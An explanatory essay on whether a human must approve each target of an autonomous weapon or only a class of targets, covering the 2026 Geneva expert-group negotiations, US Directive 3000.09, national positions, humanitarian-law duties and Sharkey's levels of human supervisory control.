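# Must a human approve each target of an autonomous weapon, or only the class of targets?

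## What it means to approve a target or a class of targets

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage a target without further human intervention. Landmines are an old and simple example. Others include ship-mounted guns that shoot down missiles and small aircraft that circle over an area until they find a radar and dive into it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and nearly always with an operator watching. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC also sees militaries moving towards using autonomous weapons against more kinds of target and in more kinds of place.

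A person always decides to switch an autonomous weapon on, whether they approve each target or only a class of targets. Under individual approval, a person also decides, before launch or at the moment of attack, which particular object or person the weapon will strike. Under class approval, a person decides what kind of target the weapon may strike, usually within limits of place, time and number, and the weapon picks the particular one. States, lawyers, campaigners and engineers disagree about whether class approval leaves humans with enough control.

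Take a single munition, a small armed drone with a camera, a heat sensor and enough computing power to recognise vehicles and people. A commander could launch it under any of these orders:

1. Strike the tank seen at this point.
2. Strike the column of six tanks that a drone crew has just located.
3. Strike any tank of this type inside a box 4 km by 5 km during the next 30 minutes.
4. Strike any armed person inside that box during the same 30 minutes.

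Under order 1, the commander picks the tank. The munition may steer itself and correct its aim, but it has only one target. Under order 2, the commander picks the column and the munition picks one of its six tanks. This choice is real but small, because the crew has seen every tank in the column and the commander would keep all six on the target list. Under order 3, the commander picks a type of vehicle and an area of 20 square kilometres, and the munition picks the tank. At launch, nobody needs to know how many such tanks are in the area, or whether there are any.

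Order 4 divides the work as order 3 does, with the munition picking the person, but the class is different. An enemy tank will very probably still be a lawful target in half an hour. Someone carrying a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer, and a soldier can gain protection from attack within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier laying down a weapon and raising both hands, movements that could look on a sensor much like those of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire.

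### How a sensor match becomes a strike

Identifying a target means working out what a detected thing is. Selecting it means choosing it for attack over other candidates. Engaging it means applying force to it. An engagement is one application of force to one target, so a single attack may contain many engagements.

Selection is the hardest step to define. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) points out that choosing requires a pool of candidates, some criteria and a decision, and that military staffs normally narrow the pool in stages. When an operator names a category and a machine then finds a member of it, who selected the target depends on which of these acts count as selection. If both do, the human has a share in the selection even under order 3. A definition that counts only the last act makes the machine the sole selector,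 but only because it leaves out what the human contributed. The usual official definitions, including those in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 and the draft text before the Geneva negotiators in June 2026, do not resolve this.

An autonomous weapon identifies targets using a target profile, which is the pattern of sensor data, such as a shape, heat or radar signature, that makes it apply force. The British campaign organisation Article 36 has based much of its policy thinking on this idea. Its *Target profiles* (2019) describes a three-stage process. Sensors produce data about the surroundings. Software, or a mechanism as simple as a spring, then compares the data with the profile. If they match and any other conditions are met, the weapon applies force at that time and place, without anyone having looked at what triggered it.

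Landmines show the process in its simplest form. A common profile for an anti-personnel mine is a weight above 10 kg, while an anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150 kg. Certain torpedoes use sound, and certain missile-defence systems use radar returns. In every case the designers have had to replace a human idea ("enemy soldier", "enemy tank") with features that a sensor can measure. Those features never match the idea exactly, so the 10 kg mine will also explode under a child or a cow.

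Article 36 gives another example, a weapon that seeks the heat of vehicle engines. The commander wants to hit armoured vehicles, but civilian vehicles have engines too. Suppose the box in order 3 holds two tanks and eight civilian lorries, all with their engines running, and the munition is equally likely to meet any of them first. Its chance of hitting a tank is then 2 in 10, however well the sensor works. A narrower profile would improve those odds but miss some tanks whose signature does not quite fit. Machine learning can also leave a commander unable to tell what else would match the profile, because the things that fool the software need not look like a tank to a person.

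When commanders approve a class of targets, they approve a description, such as "any tank of this type", but the weapon acts on a pattern that engineers wrote or trained months earlier. The approval is only as good as the commander's understanding of how the description and the pattern differ. Limits on area and time help because they reduce the number of things that could happen to match the pattern, and because the commander can know a small area better than a large one.

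### Where existing weapons fall

The US Department of Defense was already sorting weapons by human role in its 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which defined semi-autonomous, human-supervised and autonomous weapons. Writing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sharpened those definitions by asking what the human has decided about specific targets. They sort weapons into three categories:

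- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human has chosen. The human is "in the loop".
- A human-supervised autonomous weapon picks its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it. The human is "on the loop".
- A fully autonomous weapon picks its own targets and nobody can monitor it and intervene. The human is "out of the loop".

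A homing missile is classed as semi-autonomous, even though it may do a good deal by itself. Some air-to-air missiles fly to a point in the sky, switch on their seeker there and attack whatever fits their parameters. The pilot has to arrange the shot so that only the intended aircraft are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

A missile-defence gun is normally a supervised weapon, which its crew can halt. Sari describes how the US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, searches, detects, evaluates, tracks, fires and checks for a kill with no operator input during the engagement. Scharre and Horowitz concede that a crew may not be able to stop such a weapon until after it has fired a wrong shot, though in time to prevent another.

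Their example of full autonomy is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into any radar that meets its criteria. They compare it with the HARM, an American missile that also homes on radars. The HARM has a range of 90 km and a speed above 1,200 km/h, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes, and whoever fires it must already know of a radar to fire at or waste the missile. The Harpy can search for at least 2.7 hours. It belongs in a different category because of the time and space it has to search, even if its sensor is no more sophisticated than the HARM's.

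Under this scheme, the imagined munition is semi-autonomous when given order 1 or 2. With order 3 or 4 it is fully autonomous, or supervised if a crew has a live picture and a working abort command.

Not everyone would put order 2 there. Sensor-fused weapons scatter submunitions that each seek out a vehicle, typically a tank. Scharre and Horowitz treat the targeting decision as human, because the weapon cannot search far and is useless unless someone launches it at a known group of vehicles. The ICRC lists sensor-fused munitions among existing autonomous weapons, because a sensor match triggers the strike. An attack on a known column is therefore individual approval on the first view and approval of a very narrow class on the second. Scharre and Horowitz's test seems more useful for judging what a person has approved, because it depends on what that person knew. But it also depends partly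 on how crews use the weapon. If the same submunitions had fuel for an hour, nothing in the hardware would stop someone from launching them into an area where they knew of no vehicles.

### Specificity, timing and the chance to refuse

These categories combine three things that can vary separately: how specific the approval is (this tank, these six tanks, or any tank), when the person gives it, and whether the person has the time and information to say no.

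People can approve a specific target long before the weapon hits it. A cruise missile may fly for several hours, and Scharre and Horowitz note that its controllers may have no up-to-date view of the target just before impact. They approved one building based on what it is and a general estimate of who was likely to be near it. Some cruise missiles can be given a new target in flight, but others cannot be recalled after launch. People who approve only a class of targets can still supervise the weapon live, as when a ship's crew watches its missile-defence gun operate.

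Neither arrangement guarantees a real chance to refuse. The ship's crew is present but may have only seconds to do so. A person can also approve every target one by one without exercising any judgement. For this reason, Article 36 (2016) denied that a person is in control when "simply pressing a 'fire' button in response to indications from a computer" without understanding. A person who depends on a computer can still exercise judgement, however. A fighter pilot attacking beyond visual range sees only processed radar data, not an image of the enemy aircraft, but can weigh its height, speed and identification signals against the wider situation, and can hold fire.

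An officer who has watched the 20 square kilometres of order 3 all morning may therefore know more about what the munition will hit than one who approves a long list of individual targets at a few seconds each. Knowing that a human approved a target is of little use without also knowing when they approved it and what information they relied on. This does not show that class approval is the better practice.

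### The law, the Geneva talks and "meaningful human control"

Humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs all four orders through three basic rules. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require constant care to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify targets and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

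These legal duties apply to an "attack", and lawyers disagree on how much one attack can include. The ICRC counts each occasion on which an autonomous weapon selects and engages a particular person or object as an attack, which begins when a human activates the weapon. On this view, a commander who launches a munition able to hit several tanks must judge every possible strike in advance. According to SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, some also read the rule that an attack must have a "specific military objective" as allowing a class of targets, while others dispute this.

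States discuss these matters in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Informal talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) has since taken them over. The group works by consensus, so a single objecting state can hold up a text.

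The phrase that has dominated those talks, "meaningful human control", came out of an argument about British policy. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors "only a small technical step", and "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. In March 2013 a defence minister told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the two statements. The group argued that because someone always sets some parameters for a mission, a promise of human control means little until the government defines how much control it requires. It asked that operators have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting any specific object as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. It also asked that a person take a positive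 action to start each attack and that those responsible be held accountable for the outcome.

The full wording was "meaningful human control over individual attacks", not individual targets, and the 2013 paper accepted that one attack may include several target objects. Three years later, Article 36 explained its fear that autonomy would stretch the idea of an attack from a local action to a whole operation, with one legal judgement covering everything inside it. It therefore wanted boundaries in space and time, but did not say how wide they could be. Order 3 might fall within them, but the same order for a whole province and a month looks like the kind of stretching Article 36 feared.

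UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people had begun using the phrase without its last three words, so they could mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over attacks. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) reduced it to three components: people make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons; they have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful; and the weapon is tested and its operators trained to ensure effective control. None of these requires a person to choose the particular object to be attacked, so supporters of class approval can use the phrase as easily as their opponents, which may help explain why it has lasted. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the ICRC refers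 to human control over "the use of force" rather than over the target or the attack.

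## What international texts and national policies require

Neither the texts agreed in Geneva nor US policy requires a person to approve each target of an autonomous weapon. Both instead use individual approval to identify weapons that need no special rules. In 2026 diplomats spent much of their time arguing over which weapons belong in that group.

### From guiding principles to limits on a class

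States replaced the informal Geneva talks with a formal expert group in 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. These require humans to keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They also require human-machine interaction to ensure compliance with the law, but it can take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. A state could therefore claim to have met this principle by pointing to careful testing or to the decision to launch.

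The group's 2023 report addressed the choice of target more directly. It recommended that states, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage, and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A commander who approves a class of targets sets limits of this kind. The CCW's members then asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the contents of a possible treaty without agreeing to have one.

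The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft of those elements. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) lawful. Under the draft, states should ensure this through measures including limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake on its own. They should also keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter, ensure it can be switched off in time or neutralises itself, and stop it from significantly changing its own mission parameters. A separate clause prohibited any use in which the weapon's effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires.

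Order 3 from the earlier example (any tank of one type in a 20 square kilometre box for 30 minutes) would meet all these limits if the commander also capped the number of strikes. Order 4 (any armed person in the same box) might not, because the draft also asked states to restrict these weapons to "military objects". A commander who wanted an order covering a whole province for a month would have had to argue that the effects were still under adequate control, and the draft contained no figures that would have settled the argument.

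### The dispute over "specific group of targets"

When the group met for its last session on 31 August 2026, paragraph 25 of a draft report contained its working definition of these weapons, which the diplomats call a "characterisation". Under subparagraph (a), the definition covered a weapon if a human had determined only "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof", but not if the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack had determined the "specific target or group of targets". The Chair now proposed to write "specific group of targets".

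Several delegations wanted to change "specific group" of targets to "a group of specific targets". The best record of the debate is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a speech-recognition transcript with no official status. Bangladesh argued that under the wording "specific group", a weapon could find its own targets within a broad category, whereas with "a group of specific targets", a human would have picked each member. "Human control should not end with defining a category of targets", its delegate said. Panama and Colombia agreed, and both credited the wording to the ICRC. In a working paper for the session, the ICRC had insisted that states must not weaken the characterisation or reduce its scope.

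The Chair replied that he had chosen the word order on purpose. He said that if every member of the group had to be a specific target, the word "group" would add nothing, and the text could simply read "specific target or targets". Japan and South Korea also made this point about redundancy. Mexico instead proposed adopting the shorter wording, so that a weapon would fall outside the characterisation only if humans had determined the actual objectives, not if they had "merely defined the universe" from which it would choose. Austria and Switzerland said they could support this, and it was one of the Chair's two options when the day ended.

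Both sides had the grammar right but disagreed about order 2, the column of six tanks that a drone crew has just found. Under the Chair's wording, the crew has determined a specific group, so a munition sent against it is outside the characterisation. Under the wording that Bangladesh and Mexico wanted, the munition is outside only if finding the column counts as determining each of the six tanks.

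### Approvals that go stale

Brazil raised a different problem. An operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. A crew may have identified the column correctly at dawn, but a munition that lies dormant until evening will strike the column even if it has changed by then. Ireland made the same point that afternoon and called the exclusion a loophole because of it. The Chair tried to close the loophole by adding a condition that personnel determine the specific target or group "and the moment of engagement".

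Singapore objected that an operator would then have to specify the exact time of the strike, which nobody can do for existing missiles and torpedoes because targets move. The UK had the same concern about mines, loitering munitions and precision-guided munitions, and suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead. Türkiye pointed out that the exclusion would now have two conditions, so a fire-and-forget missile aimed by a human at a known target could fail the second and count as an autonomous weapon. Pakistan wanted both conditions so that the text would still cover any weapon released against a set of targets over a long period, with the timing of each strike left to the weapon.

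Bangladesh pointed out that the condition might also be too easy to meet, since a commander could claim to have determined the moment by setting a time window of several hours. Brazil and Ireland were open to the British wording. The United States proposed "the timing of the attack". India asked what "circumstances of engagement" meant and where the term came from.

The British and Singaporean objection is convincing for a missile fired at a known ship. It is weaker for mines and for loitering munitions that search for a type of target. If nobody has picked the particular target, those weapons already fall within the characterisation, whatever the text requires about timing. India and Singapore also argued that time limits belonged in paragraph 38, among the measures on how to use these weapons. That does not answer Brazil's point, because the measures in paragraph 38 would not apply to a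 weapon that paragraph 25 excludes.

### The Chair's recorded reading

On 4 September, the last day, the Chair read his understanding of "specific group of targets" into the record before the group adopted the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, he said it means a grouping that the personnel responsible for the attack "have themselves determined", such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". On his reading, limiting a weapon to a category or class, within which the weapon itself determines what to engage, does not exclude it from the characterisation. He invited comments. Only Türkiye spoke, and it said it was not going to talk about paragraph 25.

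On this reading, orders 1 and 2 fall outside the characterisation, and orders 3 and 4 fall inside it. That meets most of Bangladesh's concern without using its wording. Some doubt remains about how well personnel must know a formation to have "identified" it, for instance if they have an intelligence report of a tank company in a valley but have not seen any of the tanks. The Chair's statement also set no limit on how old the identification can be, which was Brazil's point. Later negotiators may give the statement as much or as little weight as they like, because it is a chairman's explanation of a text that is not itself a treaty.

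Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the adopted opening of the paragraph. That opening covers weapons and technological components that, in combination, can find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator stepping in. Sari thinks this wording leaves key questions unresolved. In a networked force, one sensor may detect a possible target, a separate program may validate it and a third unit may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next.

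The characterisation is also awkward because its opening words depend on what a weapon can do, while the exclusion depends on what people decided before a particular attack. The small munition in the example has the same capability under all four orders. If both parts apply as the Chair explained them, whether it fits the characterisation depends on its orders, and nobody could classify it by inspecting it.

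### A definition, not a duty

None of this requires anyone to approve targets individually. Paragraph 25 characterises the weapons that the rest of the text covers, and the Chair told delegates on 31 August that the paragraph was "not about human control". The text covers a weapon when the commander chooses only a type of tank to attack, rather than a particular tank, and the commander must then follow the provisions on control, testing and accountability. The drafters are unlikely to have meant to forbid class approval, since they wrote rules for using weapons that depend on it. France added that weapons outside the characterisation remain subject to humanitarian law, so leaving them out creates no legal void.

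Türkiye made its reading of the report's control provisions a condition of joining the consensus. It understood the references to control and human judgement as adding nothing to existing law and as not requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. Other delegations did not have to accept this reading.

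Austria complained at a preparatory meeting the following week that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute (United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down". The December 2025 limits are therefore best read as a record of the draft at that time, not as rules that states later accepted.

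### The November mandate and the General Assembly

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates by video to move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Midway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

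Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the final night of the UN talks. At about two in the morning, the draft called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames the United States as well as Russia for the weakening. News reports describe the outcome more neutrally. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the date for developing the rules, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that states left open whether the rules would be binding.

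Support is much wider in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 1 December 2025, the Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The resolution urged the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), which covers the earlier committee vote. In autumn 2026, Stop Killer Robots reported another vote in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and a vote for negotiations does not show whether a government would accept human approval of only the class of targets.

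### US Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense made a very similar distinction long before the Geneva group did. Under Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), a briefing for members of Congress, puts fire-and-forget missiles in this category.

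The Directive permits both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify what level is appropriate. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what class of target to release a weapon, so order 3 is possible under the Directive. The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions.

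The main difference between the categories is who has to sign off on the weapon. Besides the ordinary weapons review, the Congressional Research Service describes a second review by senior officials for lethal autonomous weapons and for some semi-autonomous and supervised ones. Under the January 2023 version of the Directive, senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions cover:

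- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, if they select only objects and not people
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. A munition built for order 3 or order 4 would need the review. A supervised Phalanx gun defending a crewed ship against missiles would not.

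Congress does not require a human decision on each target either, but according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, it does require notice of any waiver, notice within 30 days of any change to the Directive, and an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The definitions were still in dispute in July 2026, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating them.

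### National positions compared

Few governments have said directly whether a human must approve each target or only the class of targets, though the Netherlands has come closer than most. In 2015 two bodies that advise its government, the AIV on international affairs and the CAVV on international law, published *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control*. They placed human control in a "wider loop", in which people set the target criteria, choose the weapon, weigh the likely harm to civilians and decide to launch. The weapon may then find targets that match the criteria, even if nobody can stop it after launch. The two bodies thus explicitly defended class approval, and they used the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" to describe it.

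The Netherlands also joined Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden in a two-tier proposal in 2022. States would give up weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would regulate other autonomous weapons. Order 3 would go into the regulated tier because a commander who sets a class, an area and a time limit has kept some control, so the weapon does not operate "completely" outside it.

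The table compares these positions with those of other governments. The last column is an interpretation, since most of these governments have argued about which weapons the rules should cover, not which kinds of approval to allow.

| State or group | What a human must decide | Is approving a class enough? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Enough to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Yes, after senior review unless exempt |
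| United Kingdom | Enough to amount to "context-appropriate human involvement" | Yes, where the context allows |
| Netherlands (AIV/CAVV advice) | Target criteria, choice of weapon and launch | Yes |
| European two-tier proposal | Enough to keep the weapon under human control and a chain of command | Yes, under regulation |
| Austria | Enough for humans "always" to remain in control | Unclear; it wants a binding protocol to draw the line |
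| Latin American states | The actual targets (Mexico) and the circumstances of engagement (Brazil), if a weapon is to fall outside the text | Not enough to escape the new rules |
| China | Enough that the weapon does not run its whole task without human control | Yes, for nearly all weapons |
| Russia | Whatever form of control each state chooses | Yes, if the state so decides |
| Türkiye | Mission parameters, in advance | Yes |

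Of the states that spoke on 31 August, Bangladesh came closest to demanding, as a matter of principle, that a human approve each target. Russia was furthest from that position. It told the preparatory meeting that human control matters for compliance with humanitarian law, but that states should decide the forms and methods of that control themselves, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

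China has supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but its 2018 working paper to the expert group described them so narrowly that a ban on this basis would cover almost no real systems. The paper gave them five characteristics: they are lethal, they carry out the whole task without human intervention or control, nobody can stop them once started, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five. A munition sent out under order 4 with a working abort command would lack the third, and its 30-minute limit and target profile would count against the others.

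On 31 August China proposed a simpler change with a similar effect, which was to limit paragraph 25 to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". The text would then not cover a munition built to destroy tanks, even though it kills the crew, or the Harpy, which attacks radars. In reply, the Chair cited the German 88-millimetre gun, which was built to shoot down aircraft but became famous for destroying tanks. In his statement on the last day, he recorded that the group had considered tests based on design purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

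## The legal and moral arguments

Military lawyers who defend class approval start from the wording of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main modern rules on attacks. Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Neither article mentions a separate decision on each target. A commander who releases several munitions under order 3 (any tank of one type, in a box of 20 square kilometres, within 30 minutes) has planned and decided upon an attack, whichever tanks the munitions hit.

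In 2013 Michael Schmitt, a law professor and former US Air Force lawyer, and Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, argued in *"Out of the Loop"* that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, because people still decide when and where to use them and what they may attack. But they accepted that a commander must use a human-controlled weapon if that is feasible and would spare civilians without reducing the military advantage. In 2016 Chris Jenks, a former US Army lawyer, wrote in *False Rubicons, Moral Panic, & Conceptual Cul-de-sacs* that campaigners were objecting to a step that armed forces had taken decades earlier. Even so, he suggested a moratorium on autonomous weapons that mainly target people.

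More recent writing from West Point, the US military academy, also relies on existing law. The Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026) quotes Megan Ezekannagha as saying that new AI systems "do not change what the law demands". But she was writing about software that helps soldiers find and validate enemy artillery, so her article supports class approval only indirectly.

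Treaties on older weapons are evidence of whether states accept approval by class, which is how mines have always worked. According to the ICRC, a 1996 protocol required fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. The 1997 mine ban treaty then outlawed mines that a person sets off, but not anti-vehicle mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each can "detect and engage a single target object" and has self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Many states have therefore accepted weapons that find their own targets, provided that those targets are objects. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the 1997 or 2008 treaty, so those rules do not bind them.

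### Duties that continue after launch

The most serious legal difficulty for class approval comes from Article 57, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military. Sari argues that this duty concerns the particular object, not its class. An attacker may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. The Yugoslavia tribunal took the same approach. When it tried Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In a later case over attacks on Sarajevo, the tribunal's appeal judges refused to infer from the character of a zone that attacks there were lawful.

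Sari divides verification into four steps: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one assessed. A commander giving order 3 can establish in advance that tanks of this type are lawful targets, but the last step has to wait until a munition has found an object. Sari concludes that nobody can complete verification by the time the weapon is activated, whereas the ICRC expects users to have judged every possible strike by then. The disagreement also affects proportionality, because a commander cannot weigh civilian harm against the value of a target without first establishing that the target is military.

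If Sari is right, either a person or the machine must finish the job after launch. He examines how operators and machines can share the four steps, and does not infer that a person must finish it. The duty also requires only what is feasible. Diplomats settled on that standard in the 1970s after rejecting a draft that would have made attackers "ensure" that they had identified targets correctly.

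Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or that civilian harm would be excessive. A defender of class approval can reply that this duty does not arise when nobody is watching the attack, as with a cruise missile that its crew cannot recall. The ICRC disagrees, holding that instructions given in advance are not enough on their own and that choosing an autonomous weapon does not release a commander from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a weapon that someone can stop is available and would reduce civilian harm, the law may require the commander to use it. Schmitt and Thurnher conceded much the same.

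This amounts to a duty to supervise where possible, which is less demanding than a duty to approve each target. According to the ICRC (2019), supervision requires awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so.

Article 51(5)(a) also prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separated military objectives in a town or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. The drafters had area bombing in mind, and a defender of order 3 can point out that each munition hits one tank and does not hit the streets between tanks. But the ICRC notes that the 1996 protocol applies the ban on area bombardment to mines, so states have already extended it to weapons that their targets set off. If the ban also covers order 3, a commander could not treat a town with tanks in four districts as one target with one estimate of civilian harm. The commander would have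 to assess each district separately, though not each tank.

Many states, including the UK, France and Germany, say they judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this where the strikes belong together, for example when loitering munitions hit several radars as part of one attack on an air-defence system. Otherwise, it wants the advantage of each strike weighed separately.

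### How much limits and reviewers help

A made-up example helps compare tight limits with individual review. Suppose an area contains 20 enemy tanks, and a commander releases enough munitions to send one at every object the software identifies as a tank. The software detects 95% of the tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. If a human reviews each strike, the reviewer stops half of the wrong strikes and none of the correct ones.

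| Civilian vehicles in the area | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes, no reviewer | Wrong strikes, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 19 | 4 (17%) | 2 (10%) |
| 2,000 | 19 | 20 (51%) | 10 (34%) |

The software is the same in both rows. It correctly classifies 99% of civilian vehicles, but when 2,000 of them are in the area, most of its strikes are on civilian vehicles. A commander can therefore learn little about an order from the weapon's test results without also knowing what else is in the area.

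Choosing the area with 400 civilian vehicles instead of the one with 2,000 prevents 16 wrong strikes, while adding the reviewer to the busier area prevents 10. The reviewer would have to catch 80% of the errors to prevent as many as the change of area does. Using both measures leaves only two wrong strikes.

Some limits reduce the number of wrong strikes but not the share of strikes that are wrong. If the vehicles are evenly spread and the commander halves the box, it will contain about 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. The number of wrong strikes falls to about 10, but 51% of strikes are still wrong. Capping the number of strikes also reduces the total damage without making each strike more likely to be right. To do that, a limit has to raise the ratio of tanks to civilian vehicles by keeping the weapon where there are tanks and few civilians.

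The assumption about the reviewer is generous, since a real reviewer would also stop some correct strikes and might approve nearly everything. A reviewer who sees the same blurred image as the software may make the same mistakes.

States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway requires this to be more likely than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". With 400 civilian vehicles and no reviewer, a strike has an 83% chance of being correct, which would pass the Norwegian test but might fail the French one. With 2,000 vehicles, a strike would fail both. The ICRC is stricter and considers an attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. By that standard, even the four wrong strikes in the first row would make the order unlawful.

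### Sharkey's case for deliberation

The reviewer in this example approves or rejects whatever the software proposes. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, considers that arrangement unacceptable. He distinguishes five levels of human supervisory control:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack.
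3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey's argument rests on psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slow deliberation. Automatic reasoning works well for routine tasks, but it tends to suppress doubt and ignore missing evidence. Level 3 encourages it, because the easiest response to a proposal is to accept it. Level 4 is worse, since doing nothing counts as consent. Sharkey considers level 1 the proper standard and would accept level 2 only if the person deliberates about each choice. That person must understand the target area at the time of the attack, be able to notice changes, have time to consider whether the strike is necessary and what else it may damage, and have a way to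 call it off.

Orders 3 and 4 are at level 5 unless someone can veto the strikes. But Sharkey's argument also counts against the least demanding form of individual approval. With 2,000 civilian vehicles in the area, the software would produce 39 detections, and a single reviewer with half an hour would have about 46 seconds for each. That might be enough time to spot an obvious bus, but hardly enough to deliberate about necessity and side effects. An armed force that accepted Sharkey's argument would have to strike fewer targets or employ many more reviewers.

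Sharkey's standard is hardest to apply to missile defence, where nobody has time to deliberate. He has treated weapons that react to incoming missiles and shells as a separate case. That is sensible, but in doing so he concedes that class approval can be acceptable when the targets are objects and few civilians are nearby.

### What the humanitarian organisations ask for

The ICRC does not ask for human approval of every target. An advocacy paper from the ICRC (2026) says that the aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons". It wants a treaty with two prohibitions, one on weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and one on weapons that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, its position paper asks for:

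- targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships
- limits on duration, area and the number of engagements
- use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
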